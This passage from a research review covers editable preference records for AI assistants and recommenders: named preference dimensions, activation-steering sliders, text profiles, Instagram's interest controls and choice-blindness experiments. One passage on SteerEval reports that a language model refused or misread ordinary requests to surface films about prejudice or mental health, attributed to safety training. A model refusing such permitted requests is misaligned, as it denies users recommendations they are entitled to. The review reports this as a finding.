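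A method that was bad at finding individual preferences would produce the same result, so the researchers tested theirs on artificial preferences. In an artificial population whose members often wanted opposite things, a user's own direction was 91% accurate and a single shared direction was 52% accurate. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong individual preferences with this much data, although Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss preferences that are weaker or take another form. Nam and colleagues' written summaries did gain about three points on PRISM for users in the training data, which suggests that there may be more individual preferences to find.

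Published gains from such methods also need checking. Eldagla and colleagues measured lower accuracies for *LoRe* than its creators had reported. They say that private correspondence with the creators points to a bug in the data-preparation software.

### Finding directions that have names

If training leaves the choice of coordinates open, a developer can choose ones that people understand. In *From Weights to Words*, Zachary Wojtowicz, Ayush Nayak and Jacob Andreas of MIT describe a way to do this automatically. Their system starts with an encoder, a model that turns the text of each option into 4,096 numbers. When someone picks one film over another, her choice alone doesn't show which differences mattered, because the two films differ in all 4,096 numbers.

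People narrow this down with background knowledge. The researchers' example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State, probably for its small classes and not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. Language models can also give sensible reasons for a choice, so the method collects such reasons and turns them into directions:

1. The software samples 100 pairs of options, some very similar and some very different.
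2. For each pair, a language model writes five reasons why someone might choose one option and five for the other. Each has to be a general taste, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension", that could apply to many other options.
3. The model groups the reasons into themes and condenses the themes into named dimensions. It also describes the low and high ends of each dimension.
4. For each dimension, the model compares pairs of options and judges which has more of the quality, or that the difference is negligible. It judges each pair twice with the order reversed, and the software keeps only consistent verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a score for each option.
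5. The software looks for a direction among the 4,096 numbers that reproduces these scores. It uses ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum and penalises large weights.

For films, one of the ten dimensions is "Emotional Depth". Films at the low end, such as *Meet the Spartans*, have little character development or emotional engagement, while those at the high end, such as *The Color Purple*, have rich character development and emotional resonance. Others include humour, action and suspense. The researchers also produced ten dimensions for moral dilemmas and fifteen each for wines and chatbot responses.

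### Combining choices with corrections

Once the directions are set, the software represents each choice as ten numbers, the differences between the two options on the ten dimensions. It uses these numbers to estimate ten weights for the user.

The software can also prompt her for corrections. After each choice, it shows the three dimensions on which the options differed most, relative to the usual range, with a statement for each, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". She keeps or removes each statement in the affirm/remove version, and can change its level in the category select version. For films, the five levels run from "prefer to skip" to "love". The software averages her responses on each dimension and rescales the averages to match the size of the weights estimated from choices alone.

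The final weights θ are those that minimise

−Σₜ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜᵀθ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term measures how poorly the weights fit her choices. The vector uₜ holds the ten differences for choice t, and yₜ is 1 if she took the first option and 0 if she took the other, so multiplying by 2yₜ − 1 makes the sign of the differences match her choice. The function σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the weighted difference. The second term penalises large weights, so that a few choices don't produce an extreme profile. The third penalises the weights' distance from θ̄, the averages of her corrections.

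The numbers λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. If her choices give no information about a dimension, its weight will be μθ̄/(λ + μ), where θ̄ is the weight implied by her corrections. In the live experiment on moral dilemmas, μ was 2 and λ was 0.01, so such a weight would be 99.5% of θ̄. If μ were zero, her corrections would have no effect.

In the flight example, the traveller's choice of flight A might produce the statements "You like nonstop flights" and "You like late departures". If she removes the second, the software counts a zero for departure time, which moves the estimate from the weights (−1, 2, 2) towards (−1, 4, 0). Removing a statement doesn't record the opposite preference, so she would need the version with five levels to say that she likes leaving early.

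These statements describe only the latest choice. If a user picks a film with far more action than the alternative, the suggested level is "love", even if they chose quiet films in every earlier trial. The fitted weights appear only in the profile at the end, which lists the user's five highest and five lowest dimensions.

### Two experiments with people

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, then tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each participant did five practice trials and made 20 choices. A third of the participants only made choices, a third could also affirm or remove statements, and a third could also select a category. To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted each choice from the participant's other choices. Participants then compared two profiles of themselves and rated one prediction from each model.

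For people who only chose, the comparison model used ten random directions. For the others, it used the named dimensions without their corrections.

| | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films | Preference for the corrected profile, dilemmas | Preference for the corrected profile, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points | Not tested | Not tested |
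| Adding affirm/remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Adding category select | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The preference scores come from a six-point scale on which positive numbers favour the profile that used the corrections. All the results in the table are statistically significant except the −0.7.

For films, affirming or removing statements did not make the predictions more accurate. But participants preferred the resulting profiles and rated their predictions as more accurate, possibly because they had just approved many of the statements behind the profiles, which therefore repeated their own answers. A user's approval of a profile is therefore poor evidence that it predicts her choices.

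The gap between approval and accuracy is wider than the table shows. Its accuracy figures use values of λ and μ that the researchers selected after the experiment, using some participants to choose the values and others to test them. Participants had judged profiles that used the original values. With those values, affirm/remove added 1.8 points on dilemmas and 0.1 on films, and category select added 1.1 and 0.5. Only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. On films, both groups preferred profiles that were not detectably more accurate.

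It's also unclear how much of the gain on dilemmas came from what participants knew about themselves. Someone who affirmed every statement would tell the software nothing new, but her responses would still pull the weights towards the average qualities of the options she had chosen. This might improve predictions when there are only 20 choices to learn from. The experiments didn't include a comparison with software that affirmed every statement automatically, which would have shown how much the participants added.

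Corrections helped most after the first few choices and helped less as more choices came in. This suggests they would be more useful to an assistant with a new user than to one that already has years of a user's bookings.

### What the named dimensions leave out

Ten random directions are a weak baseline because they capture, on average, only about 0.24% of the variation among options (10 out of 4,096). The named dimensions capture 15.1% for dilemmas and 14.6% for films. Principal components, the ten directions along which the options vary most, are a stronger baseline. They capture about 26% and 31%, but they have no names. The named dimensions still predicted choices better than principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Using named dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, at least compared with the same number of unnamed ones.

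*From Weights to Words* does not report a comparison with an unrestricted model that could use all 4,096 numbers. Such a model might do worse after 20 choices, because many different sets of weights would fit them, and better after several hundred. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much accuracy a user loses by having a profile she can read.

For chatbot responses, the fifteen named dimensions capture only 6.2% of the variation, while fifteen principal components would capture about 43%. The named dimensions also overlap more than in the other domains. These figures come from only 50 responses, and the researchers ran no experiment with people in this domain. Low coverage doesn't prove that the dimensions are bad, because most differences between two texts don't matter to anyone. But the list, which includes conciseness, structure and sustainability, has no entry for dry wit, so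 a user who likes dry wit can't find or edit that preference.

The method also needs a defined domain and a set of options before it can begin. A personal assistant handles flights, emails and dinner plans, but the researchers didn't test whether dimensions from one domain would work in another. The best value of μ differed between dilemmas and films, so they recommend a pilot with about 50 people for each new domain.

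### Steering a chatbot with a slider

A named direction can also change what a language model writes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a technique called activation steering adds a chosen vector to them:

h ← h + d · v

Here h stands for the activations, v is a direction representing a quality such as luxury, and d is its strength. A negative d pushes the answer towards the opposite quality. The model's weights don't change, and a user's record can be as short as one number per dimension.

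Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, applied this to cost (budget to luxury), ambiance (touristy to hipster), age (children to adults), time of day (evening to morning) and culture (Asian to American). To find each direction, they had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 sample suggestions for each end. They passed these through the model they wanted to steer and trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell the two sets apart. They used the classifier's coefficients as the direction and applied it at the layers where the classifier worked best.

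The researchers tested five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters on 30 questions about travel, food and gifts. They measured the effect of steering by comparing the answers with Yelp reviews from each end of a dimension, such as reviews of places in the lowest and highest price brackets. The effect grew nearly in proportion to steering strength within a moderate range, but beyond that the text began to degrade. Steering with two preferences at once also worked, although the researchers chose the least related pair, culture and age.

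However, the slider can overpower what the user types. Adding a request for budget or luxury options to the question significantly changed how expensive the suggestions were in only one of the five models, gemma-2-9b-it. The researchers used this model in their user study so that participants could still influence the chatbot by typing.

Fourteen people each tried four versions of the chatbot, each with a different task, such as planning a trip to Paris or looking for a present for a friend. Beforehand, they rated their own preference on the relevant dimension. The PROMPT version had no steering. SELECT had a slider from −100 to 100. CALIBRATE set the steering strength by asking the user to compare pairs of sample answers, usually in two or three rounds. LEARN adjusted the strength during the conversation by estimating how dissatisfied the user was in each message and which way they wanted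 the answers to move. It also displayed the current estimate, such as "35% budget".

| | PROMPT | SELECT | CALIBRATE | LEARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the strength and the chatbot's answers | No steering | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between the user's own rating and the answers | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Strength on the same side of neutral as the user's rating | No steering | 86% | 86% | 57% |
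| Average distance between the strength and the rating, in slider points | No steering | 28 | 41 | 50 |
| Participants who chose it as the version they would most likely use again | 0 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

SELECT gave people the most accurate setting, and that setting was clearly related to the answers. LEARN picked the right side of neutral barely more often than chance. Bo and colleagues suggest that LEARN's simple analysis of tone and wording couldn't handle the variety of what people typed.

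CALIBRATE's answers matched people's ratings best, but the strength setting had almost no relationship with the answers, so it can't easily explain the match. People's typed messages may have mattered more. One participant's calibration ended at −75, well towards budget, but he then asked for diamond studs and designer brands. The correlations are also less certain than they look, because they count each chatbot message separately and only 14 people took part.

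The claim that people preferred steering to typing alone needs similar caution. On average, participants rated SELECT about the same as PROMPT. Only CALIBRATE was rated significantly higher than PROMPT for satisfaction and for how well people expected it to remember their preferences. The other evidence compares PROMPT with each participant's favourite version, which biases the result towards steering because it uses the best of several ratings for each person. In the interviews, some people liked direct control, while others found it easier to let the chatbot learn from conversation.

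### Does "emotional depth" mean the same thing to the user and the model?

All of this editing depends on the label accurately describing what the direction does. Suppose someone increases "emotional depth" because she likes films that make her cry. *From Weights to Words* also includes character development in its definition, so the system may recommend slow character studies instead of the sentimental films with thin characters that she had in mind.

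The experiments don't show how often this happens, partly because participants were first taught the system's definitions, which an ordinary user would not be. In each practice trial, they saw a dimension and its description, picked the option that had more of it, and found out whether they agreed with the language model's score. Their answers could have been used to test the labels, but the researchers used the trials only for training.

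Wojtowicz and colleagues did check the directions another way, by comparing each one with the line from the average of the lowest-scoring options to the average of the highest-scoring ones. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was 0.57 for "Emotional Depth", an angle of about 55 degrees. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 for the other film dimensions and from 0.72 to 0.83 for dilemmas. Two random directions, each described by 4,096 numbers, would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so the two methods found related directions. But both methods relied on the same language model's scores, so this check can't reveal whether the model scores emotional depth differently from how the user would.

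A label may also misdescribe its direction. The researchers fitted the film directions to scores for 100 films, each described by 4,096 numbers. Many directions would reproduce 100 scores exactly, and ridge regression selects one that keeps the weights small. The direction selected for emotional depth may partly follow features that accompany it in those films, such as a director or a genre. Since participants chose among the same 100 films, the experiments don't show whether the label would fit a new film.

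A direction also depends on the text used to define it. Eldagla and colleagues measured how closely their shared preference direction matched eleven named concepts. They found that the concept directions varied with the language model that wrote the example texts, and that this effect was larger than the matches themselves. They studied a reward model, not a steered chatbot, but Bo and colleagues also built their directions from a single model's examples, in their case GPT-4o's. Another model's examples might have produced a noticeably different "luxury" slider.

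Some evidence supports the labels. Category select improved predictions on both dilemmas and films once the researchers had tuned the settings, and people's corrections would have been unlikely to help if they had understood "suspense" or "humour" very differently from the system. Part of that gain, though, may come from suggestions that participants left unchanged. The steering experiments offer more independent support. Answers steered towards luxury became more like reviews of expensive places, as measured by Yelp's price brackets, which don't depend on a language model's understanding of "luxury".

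A price bracket is an unusually clear reference, though. The culture slider puts "Asian" and "American" at opposite ends of one line, which leaves no setting for someone who wants Mexican food. Even with SELECT, two of the 14 participants set the slider on the opposite side of neutral from their own earlier rating. They may have changed their minds, as many participants said they did, or understood the scale differently after seeing the answers.

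One participant preferred CALIBRATE because it could ask questions "instead of just picking a word you and an AI are defining probably differently". Comparing two sample answers lets a user set a preference without knowing how the system interprets the preference's name.

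## When users edit the record, does behaviour change as they meant?

The traveller expects the assistant to act on a preference whether she states it with a slider, a sentence or a choice between sample answers. If she deletes "dislikes leaving at dawn" from her record, the assistant may go on avoiding 06:00 flights. It may offer them but also start offering flights with stops. It may restore the deleted words a month later because it infers the same dislike from her old bookings. An assistant with an editable record may also predict her choices less well than one without. Researchers can measure each of these failures.

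| Question | What the traveller wants | How researchers measure it in a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Does the targeted behaviour change? | 06:00 flights appear again | Rank the same items before and after the edit, and see how far those with the edited attribute move |
| Does the rest stay the same? | Nonstop flights still come first | Check whether items that the edit affects equally keep their order |
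| Does the edit last? | The words stay deleted after her next ten bookings | Look again after days or weeks of new behaviour |
| What does it cost? | The assistant still predicts her choices | Hide some real choices and see whether an editable system predicts them as well as an ordinary one |

In most of these experiments, a language model makes the edits in place of a user, so the experiments can easily cover thousands of cases. But the model is given the exact change to make and states it clearly, so its edits are probably easier to follow than a real person's.

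### Large corrections, small corrections and instructions

Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2025), in *TEARS*, put Radlinski and colleagues' proposal for editable text profiles into practice, with one change. A language model summarises up to 50 of a user's ratings in about 170 words, and an encoder turns the summary into a vector, z_text. An ordinary recommender turns the same ratings into a second vector, z_ratings. The system recommends films or books from a mixture of the two:

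z = α · z_text + (1 − α) · z_ratings

The system uses only the summary when α is 1 and only the ratings when α is 0. The researchers tested three kinds of edit, all written by GPT-4-turbo or generated from a template.

For large corrections, the researchers had GPT rewrite each summary to swap the user's favourite and least favourite genres. They then scored how prominent each genre was in the top 20. A film counted 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.25 in fifteenth, and they divided each genre's total by the highest possible total. In one version trained on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the former least favourite genre's score rose by 0.74 and the former favourite's fell by 0.47 when the system used only the summary. Without the training step that aligns the two vectors, the rise was 0.41 and the fall was 0.26.

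The test of small corrections used an item from the user's later history that the system had ranked between 100th and 500th. GPT described the item's plot or themes in five words and worked them into one sentence of the summary. The item typically rose by tens of places, which shows that the system responds to a single sentence. But someone who looks at twenty recommendations still won't see a film that climbs from 300th to 260th. GPT's edits were also written to promote a specific film, whereas a user with a vague wish would not have one in mind.

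In the third test, the phrase "More [genre] movies" replaced the whole summary, with α set to 0.5 so that the user's ratings still counted. The named genre rose in all three collections tested, although steering was hardest with the Netflix ratings.

### Why niche topics are harder

Genres are an easy test because a website can offer a genre filter without a written profile. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) used 19 genres and added 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where visitors vote on whether a film contains things that might upset people. It used ten users for each genre and warning.

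A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote a profile from 50 of a user's film ratings. A simulated edit then added a sentence to the profile, such as "The user does not want to see movies where the dog dies." The same model then scored 100 films from their titles and short descriptions. Half of the films matched the topic of the edit.

Zhou and colleagues measured the change in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching film ranks above a randomly chosen non-matching one. With 50 films of each kind, a change of 0.02 in AUC moves the matching films by one place on average. Going from a random order to a perfect one would move them up 25 places. The table converts the study's results into places.

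| Edit and ranking method | User asks for more | User asks for less |
|---|---|---|
| Genres, language model | Up 5.5 places | Down 3.3 places |
| Content warnings, language model | Up 1.6 | Down 0.8 |
| Genres, with each film's label supplied | Up 8.3 | Down 7.5 |
| Content warnings, with each film's label supplied | Up 6.1 | Down 8.6 |
| All topics, embedding model | Up 3.2 | Up 2.4 |

The average effects of the language model's ranking are statistically clear but small, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. When the user asked for less of a topic, 76 of the 94 topics moved down the ranking. But asking in a profile for fewer films in which the dog dies lowered those films by only about a twentieth of a place, which is too little for the user to notice.

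Most of the difficulty with warnings came from missing facts about the films. When the researchers added a label to each description saying whether the warning applied, the average fall grew from 0.8 places to 8.6. So the model could follow the instruction but often couldn't tell which films it covered. A larger model might recognise more of the films, but no model can tell that a dog dies in a film it doesn't know from a two-line plot summary that doesn't mention it.

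The model also refused or badly misread some edits. Zhou and colleagues started with 128 warnings and dropped the 53 for which this happened in over a quarter of responses, most often when the edit was meant to bring up more films involving prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental health topics. They attribute this to safety training. Having the language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, perhaps because a rewrite removes older statements that contradict the new one, but it would also be the most work for a person to do by hand.

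### Asking for less can produce more

The embedding model turns the profile and each film's description into vectors and ranks films by how similar the vectors are. When the simulated user asked for less of a topic, the model showed her more of it, probably because any mention of horror, even a negative one, makes a profile resemble the description of a horror film. Penaloza and colleagues found the same with short instructions, where "less horror" tended to move horror films up the ranking. They therefore had the system subtract the phrase's vector instead of adding it, which works only if the system first recognises the phrase as negative.

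Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, show that training can help a recommender respond to edits as users intend. Their system, CCBR, produces written descriptions of film trailers, songs or photographs of clothes. A language model writes a profile of each user by condensing the descriptions of what they watched, played or bought. An ordinary recommender, aligned with that text, then ranks the items. When the researchers changed a liked genre in a profile to a disliked one, the standard system did not respond consistently. A second version, trained on profiles that included dislikes taken from users' low ratings, did.

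CCBR handled deleted preferences better than stated dislikes. The researchers had a language model remove every reference to one attribute from a profile, or add an attribute that was absent. They then compared the attribute's share of the top 20 recommendations before and after the edit. If 8 of the 20 were comedies before the edit and 3 were afterwards, the change is −0.25.

The edits in these tests were all simulated. Removals clearly lowered the share of the targeted film genre, while additions raised some genres much more than others. Drama's share was hard to raise or lower, possibly because about half of the films carry that label, often together with another. In the clothing data, edits about rare products such as slippers had almost no effect. CCBR responded more strongly than TEARS on the two film recommenders where both were tested.

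### Does everything else stay the same?

CCBR's strongest results are for the edited text. Öncel and colleagues used two other language models to check whether each edited clothing profile kept the user's remaining preferences and gained no new ones. For changes of colour or product category, the profiles passed this check in 98.0% to 100% of cases.

These judgements show that the language model edited the profile neatly, but not that the rest of the recommendations stayed the same. The encoder turns the entire profile into one vector, so changing one sentence can shift the ranking of unrelated items. The researchers report only how the edited attribute's share of the recommendations changed. A user who removed black from her profile would see fewer black clothes, but we can't tell from the experiment whether she would also see fewer coats.

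Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing this. Each ranking of 100 films included the one that the user actually watched next. If an edit asks for more war films, all war films should rise together and keep their order. The researchers therefore checked where the user's next film stood among the 50 films that the edit should have affected equally. The largest change came when the simulated user asked for more of a topic that the next film belonged to. The film then fell an average of 3.4 places, from 21st to about 24th. In the other three situations, it moved by a place or less.

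They conclude that the recommender largely retains earlier preferences. This seems fair, but the recommender had little knowledge of the user's taste to lose. Before the edit, it ranked the user's next film between 19th and 21st of 50, while a random order would give an average rank of 25.5. A recommender that knew the user's taste better could lose more after an edit.

### What an editable record costs in accuracy

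The usual measure of accuracy here is NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the user's choices that were hidden from the recommender appear near the top of the list. In the table, the ordinary recommender is RecVAE for TEARS and EASE for CCBR, and the TEARS summaries come from a Llama model. The two systems were scored with different versions of NDCG, so scores are comparable only within a row.

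| System and data | Ordinary recommender | Text profile only | Mixture of text and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEARS, MovieLens | 0.264 | 0.272 | 0.282 |
| TEARS, Netflix | 0.540 | 0.509 | 0.544 |
| TEARS, books | 0.176 | 0.160 | 0.179 |
| CCBR, films | 0.491 | 0.463 | Not tested |
| CCBR, clothes | 0.262 | 0.221 | Not tested |
| CCBR, songs | 0.452 | 0.327 | Not tested |

Relying on the text alone usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Öncel and colleagues describe the loss as not significant, which understates it for music, where the score fell by 28%. A newer text encoder reduced that drop to 16%, so part of the loss came from how the system encoded the profile rather than from what the profile left out.

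In TEARS, mixing in the ratings removes the loss of accuracy but gives users less control. Edits had more effect the closer α, the weight on the text, was to 1, but accuracy was highest at a value between 0 and 1. At that value, every recommendation depends partly on a vector that the user can't read or edit. If the traveller's assistant worked this way, her old bookings would still count against dawn flights after she had deleted the sentence about them.

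### Turning personalisation off

The simplest edit is to tell the system to ignore the record altogether. Mysore, Dhanania and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search*, built this option into CtrlCE, a search engine for research papers. It groups the documents in a user's history under readable concepts, such as Wikipedia categories. She can exclude a concept, or rewrite its name, which makes the software regroup her documents. Each paper's score is

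score = w · (match with the query) + (1 − w) · (match with the profile)

If the user wants no personalisation, the software drops the second part. CtrlCE then scored 0.294 on NDCG for computer science queries, down from 0.312 with the profile. A similar search model that had never used profiles scored 0.293, so switching the profile off gave the user results no worse than if she had never had one. A rival model that read a document from the user's history alongside each query fell from 0.324 to 0.226 when the researchers withheld that document. It depended on the history, so a user who asked it to ignore hers would have got worse results.

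CtrlCE also uses w to decide when to ask the user for edits. Mysore and colleagues trained w to be high when the query alone is likely to produce good results, so the software can ask only when w is low. In a user study, they found that interacting with the profile could improve the results, but better results don't show that an edit did only what the user intended.

### Real users' edits on Instagram

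Far more evidence about real edits comes from Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes the system behind the lists of interests that Instagram users can view and change. A language model infers interests from a user's recent activity, and the software keeps those that have enough activity to support them. In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests accurate. When users rejected an interest, the most common reason (41%) was that they had watched such videos without being interested in them.

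Suppose a user adds "painting". The request passes through several stages:

1. The software puts her words into a standard form and checks them against Meta's policies. If it rejects them, she sees an error message.
2. It searches for painting videos and adds them to the candidates for her feed. Her history may contain nothing about painting, so the first search relies on the topic alone.
3. It temporarily raises the scores of matching videos and can reserve a few of the top places for them.
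4. It counts how many painting videos she has recently seen, whichever part of the system supplied them. It holds back when there have been many and looks for more when there have been few.

CLEAR stores a user's additions and removals separately from the interests it infers, and gives them precedence until she changes them. An inferred interest can expire when her activity no longer supports it, but one she added, such as "painting", stays. If she removes reality television and then watches an episode, CLEAR doesn't put the interest back on her list.

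To find out which stages mattered, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with progressively more stages switched off. They measured the share of newly added interests for which the user received at least one matching video the same day.

| Stage removed, in order | Drop in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for matching videos | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved places at the top | 11.1 points |
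| Search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All of the above | 33.5 points |

The size of each stage's effect depends on the order of removal, but every stage made a difference. An edit that affects only the ranking has little effect if no painting videos are among the candidates. Similarly, if the booking tool discards departures before 08:00 when it searches, deleting the sentence about dawn from the traveller's record will change nothing.

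In normal use, the average user received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of newly added interests. This figure overstates the effect of the edits because many matching videos would have appeared anyway, so the randomised comparison is better evidence.

The effect of removing an interest is harder to judge. Guo and colleagues compared Instagram's existing filter with a version that also pushed down similar videos. With the addition, suppressed interests reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day, 21.8% less after a week and 24.0% less after four weeks. These are relative reductions, and they don't give the underlying rates, so videos about a removed interest might still appear rarely or quite often, even if the interest never returns to the list.

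People had mixed reactions to what they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an added interest and 9.90% of the others. But they also skipped the matching ones within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and spent 10% less time on each. The matches may have been poor, although another model judged 87.2% of them to be on topic. Or people may ask for things they wish they enjoyed more. The figures compare different videos rather than randomly assigned groups, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

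### How far this applies to assistants that write and act

A recommender shows many items, and its user ignores the ones she dislikes, but an assistant that books a flight picks only one. If an edit raises dawn flights by three places in the ranking on average, the booking changes only when a dawn flight reaches first place. Averages also hide individual failures. A video feed that delivers four out of five requested interests on the same day does reasonably well, but an assistant that obeyed "never buy a non-refundable ticket" four times out of five would be dangerous.

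Side effects are also harder to measure in writing than in film recommendations, where a researcher can count genre labels before and after an edit. Emails have no such labels, so if a user asks for shorter emails and they also become colder, someone has to notice the change in tone and decide whether the edit caused it. Results will probably also vary between models, as they did in Bo and colleagues' steering tests.

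Some edits should work better in an assistant than in these recommenders. An assistant can apply "no flights before 08:00" by checking the departure times in a timetable, which are much like the labels that Zhou and colleagues supplied for their films. An edit such as "no hotels with thin walls" would still depend on what the model has learned about each hotel.

CLEAR's rule that explicit edits outrank later inferences seems the easiest part to transfer, because it concerns how the software stores preferences, not what it recommends. The rule would protect a deliberate change of mind, such as the traveller's decision to take trains within Europe. But an assistant that acts for her must also determine whether an edit affects what it has already done. For example, if she deletes "dislikes leaving at dawn" on Monday, it may need to reconsider the 10:00 flight it booked on Sunday.

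## Can people tell whether a description of their preferences is right?

The traveller can correct her record only if she notices which parts are wrong. Systems with readable records generally assume that users will notice errors, so they show a user a description of herself and treat it as accurate if she approves it or leaves it alone. The traveller's approval is evidence that the description is accurate, because she knows things about herself that her bookings don't show, but people can approve a poor description.

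A description may be too vague to be wrong. "Likes a comfortable flight at a fair price" is true of almost everyone who flies. One way to catch this would be to show travellers their own description among four that the assistant wrote for other people, and ask which is theirs. If they chose correctly only about one time in five, as they would by guessing, the descriptions would contain nothing specific to them.

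She may also overlook an omission, as people did when they described their taste in articles for Li and colleagues. Or she may not know why she chooses as she does. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People took the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When explaining their choice, they described differences between the stockings, and nobody gave position as a reason.

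### Explaining a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to test whether people notice when they are given the option they rejected. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, he handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he handed them the other photograph instead.

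People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13%. They noticed at most 26%, including the swaps they mentioned only afterwards. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the ones they had made. Some of their reasons fitted only the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face they were now looking at was solemn. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

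A later experiment comes closer to a false written record. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden strip of paper then peeled away and replaced some statements with their opposites, so someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should. The experimenter had people read two reversed statements aloud, asked "so you do agree that…?" (or "don't", depending on the rating), and invited them to explain. 69% accepted at least one reversal. People with stronger views caught more reversals, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9.

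Wu tried the same kind of swap with chatbot responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses, and after four of their choices the website displayed the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had preferred a response that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The website then displayed the other response, which states that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

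But people who don't object to a swapped choice may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention, a sign of surprise. Some had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the mismatch was part of the experiment. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, however, 23 people picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass.

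| Experiment | What the researchers switched | Reported at the time | Reported at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral statements | 41% | 47% |
| Wu | Chatbot responses | 9% | Not counted by swap |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Black-and-white faces | 60% | 72% |

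The rates vary so widely that no single figure describes how often people miss such errors. Why they stay silent also matters, because an easier way to object would help if the traveller sees a false sentence and can't be bothered to fix it, but not if she doesn't see it. In that case, reminding her to be careful may not help either. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, warnings led people to detect swaps sooner but not more often.

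A short calculation shows how much her approval is worth. Let p be the share of sentences in her record that are true, a the share of true sentences she approves, and m the share of false sentences she approves. Then

P(true, given that she approved it) = p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·m]

Suppose that 80% of the sentences in a description of a user's preferences are true, and she approves 95% of those. If she also approves 10% of the false ones, a sentence she has approved has a 97% chance of being true. If she approves 53% of the false ones, as people did with reversed moral statements, the chance is 88%. If she approves 91% of them, as in Wu's experiment, the chance is 81%, barely higher than the 80% before she read the sentence.

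The traveller would probably notice more errors than the people in these experiments, who believed they were looking at their own answers. She knows that software wrote her description, and she cares about her flights. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. She would surely object to "loves leaving at dawn", but she might miss a slight distortion of something that matters little to her. To estimate m for her, the assistant could tell her that it will add a few false sentences to the record, then add them and count how many she finds.

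### What film fans changed in their summaries

The film site MovieLens gave researchers a chance to see what people do with descriptions of their own taste. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Authoring the Self*, offered its active users editable summaries for eight weeks in the spring of 2025. Each user had one summary of recent interests, one of long-term likes and one of long-term dislikes. The software wrote them as follows:

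1. It selected the top quarter and the bottom quarter of the user's ratings.
2. For the long-term summaries, it took the ten leading tags that the MovieLens community had given each film and grouped them into up to five topics. It dropped any disliked topic that closely resembled a liked one.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote one sentence about each topic.
4. For recent interests, the model wrote five sentences based on the main genres, actors, directors, release years and languages among the films she had rated highly in the past year.
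5. When the user had rated enough new films, the model rewrote the summaries and took her edits into account.

Three researchers compared 100 randomly chosen sets of summaries with the topics behind them and found 98% faithful. This check covers only the step from topics to sentences. The topics may still misrepresent the ratings, which may themselves misrepresent the person. According to one summary, a user disliked films with Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore. The software had probably grouped these tags by their wording, since the men have little in common except a first name. The user deleted the first two names and kept Moore. Another user said that they watched films with other people and rated the films afterwards, so the ratings partly reflected other people's choices, an error that comparing sentences with topics could not reveal.

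Of the 1,775 eligible users, 216 edited a summary at least once, and 120 of those did so only once. The other 1,559 made no edits. Sun and colleagues describe them as having read and reflected on their summaries, but some may never have opened the page, so the lack of edits can't count as approval.

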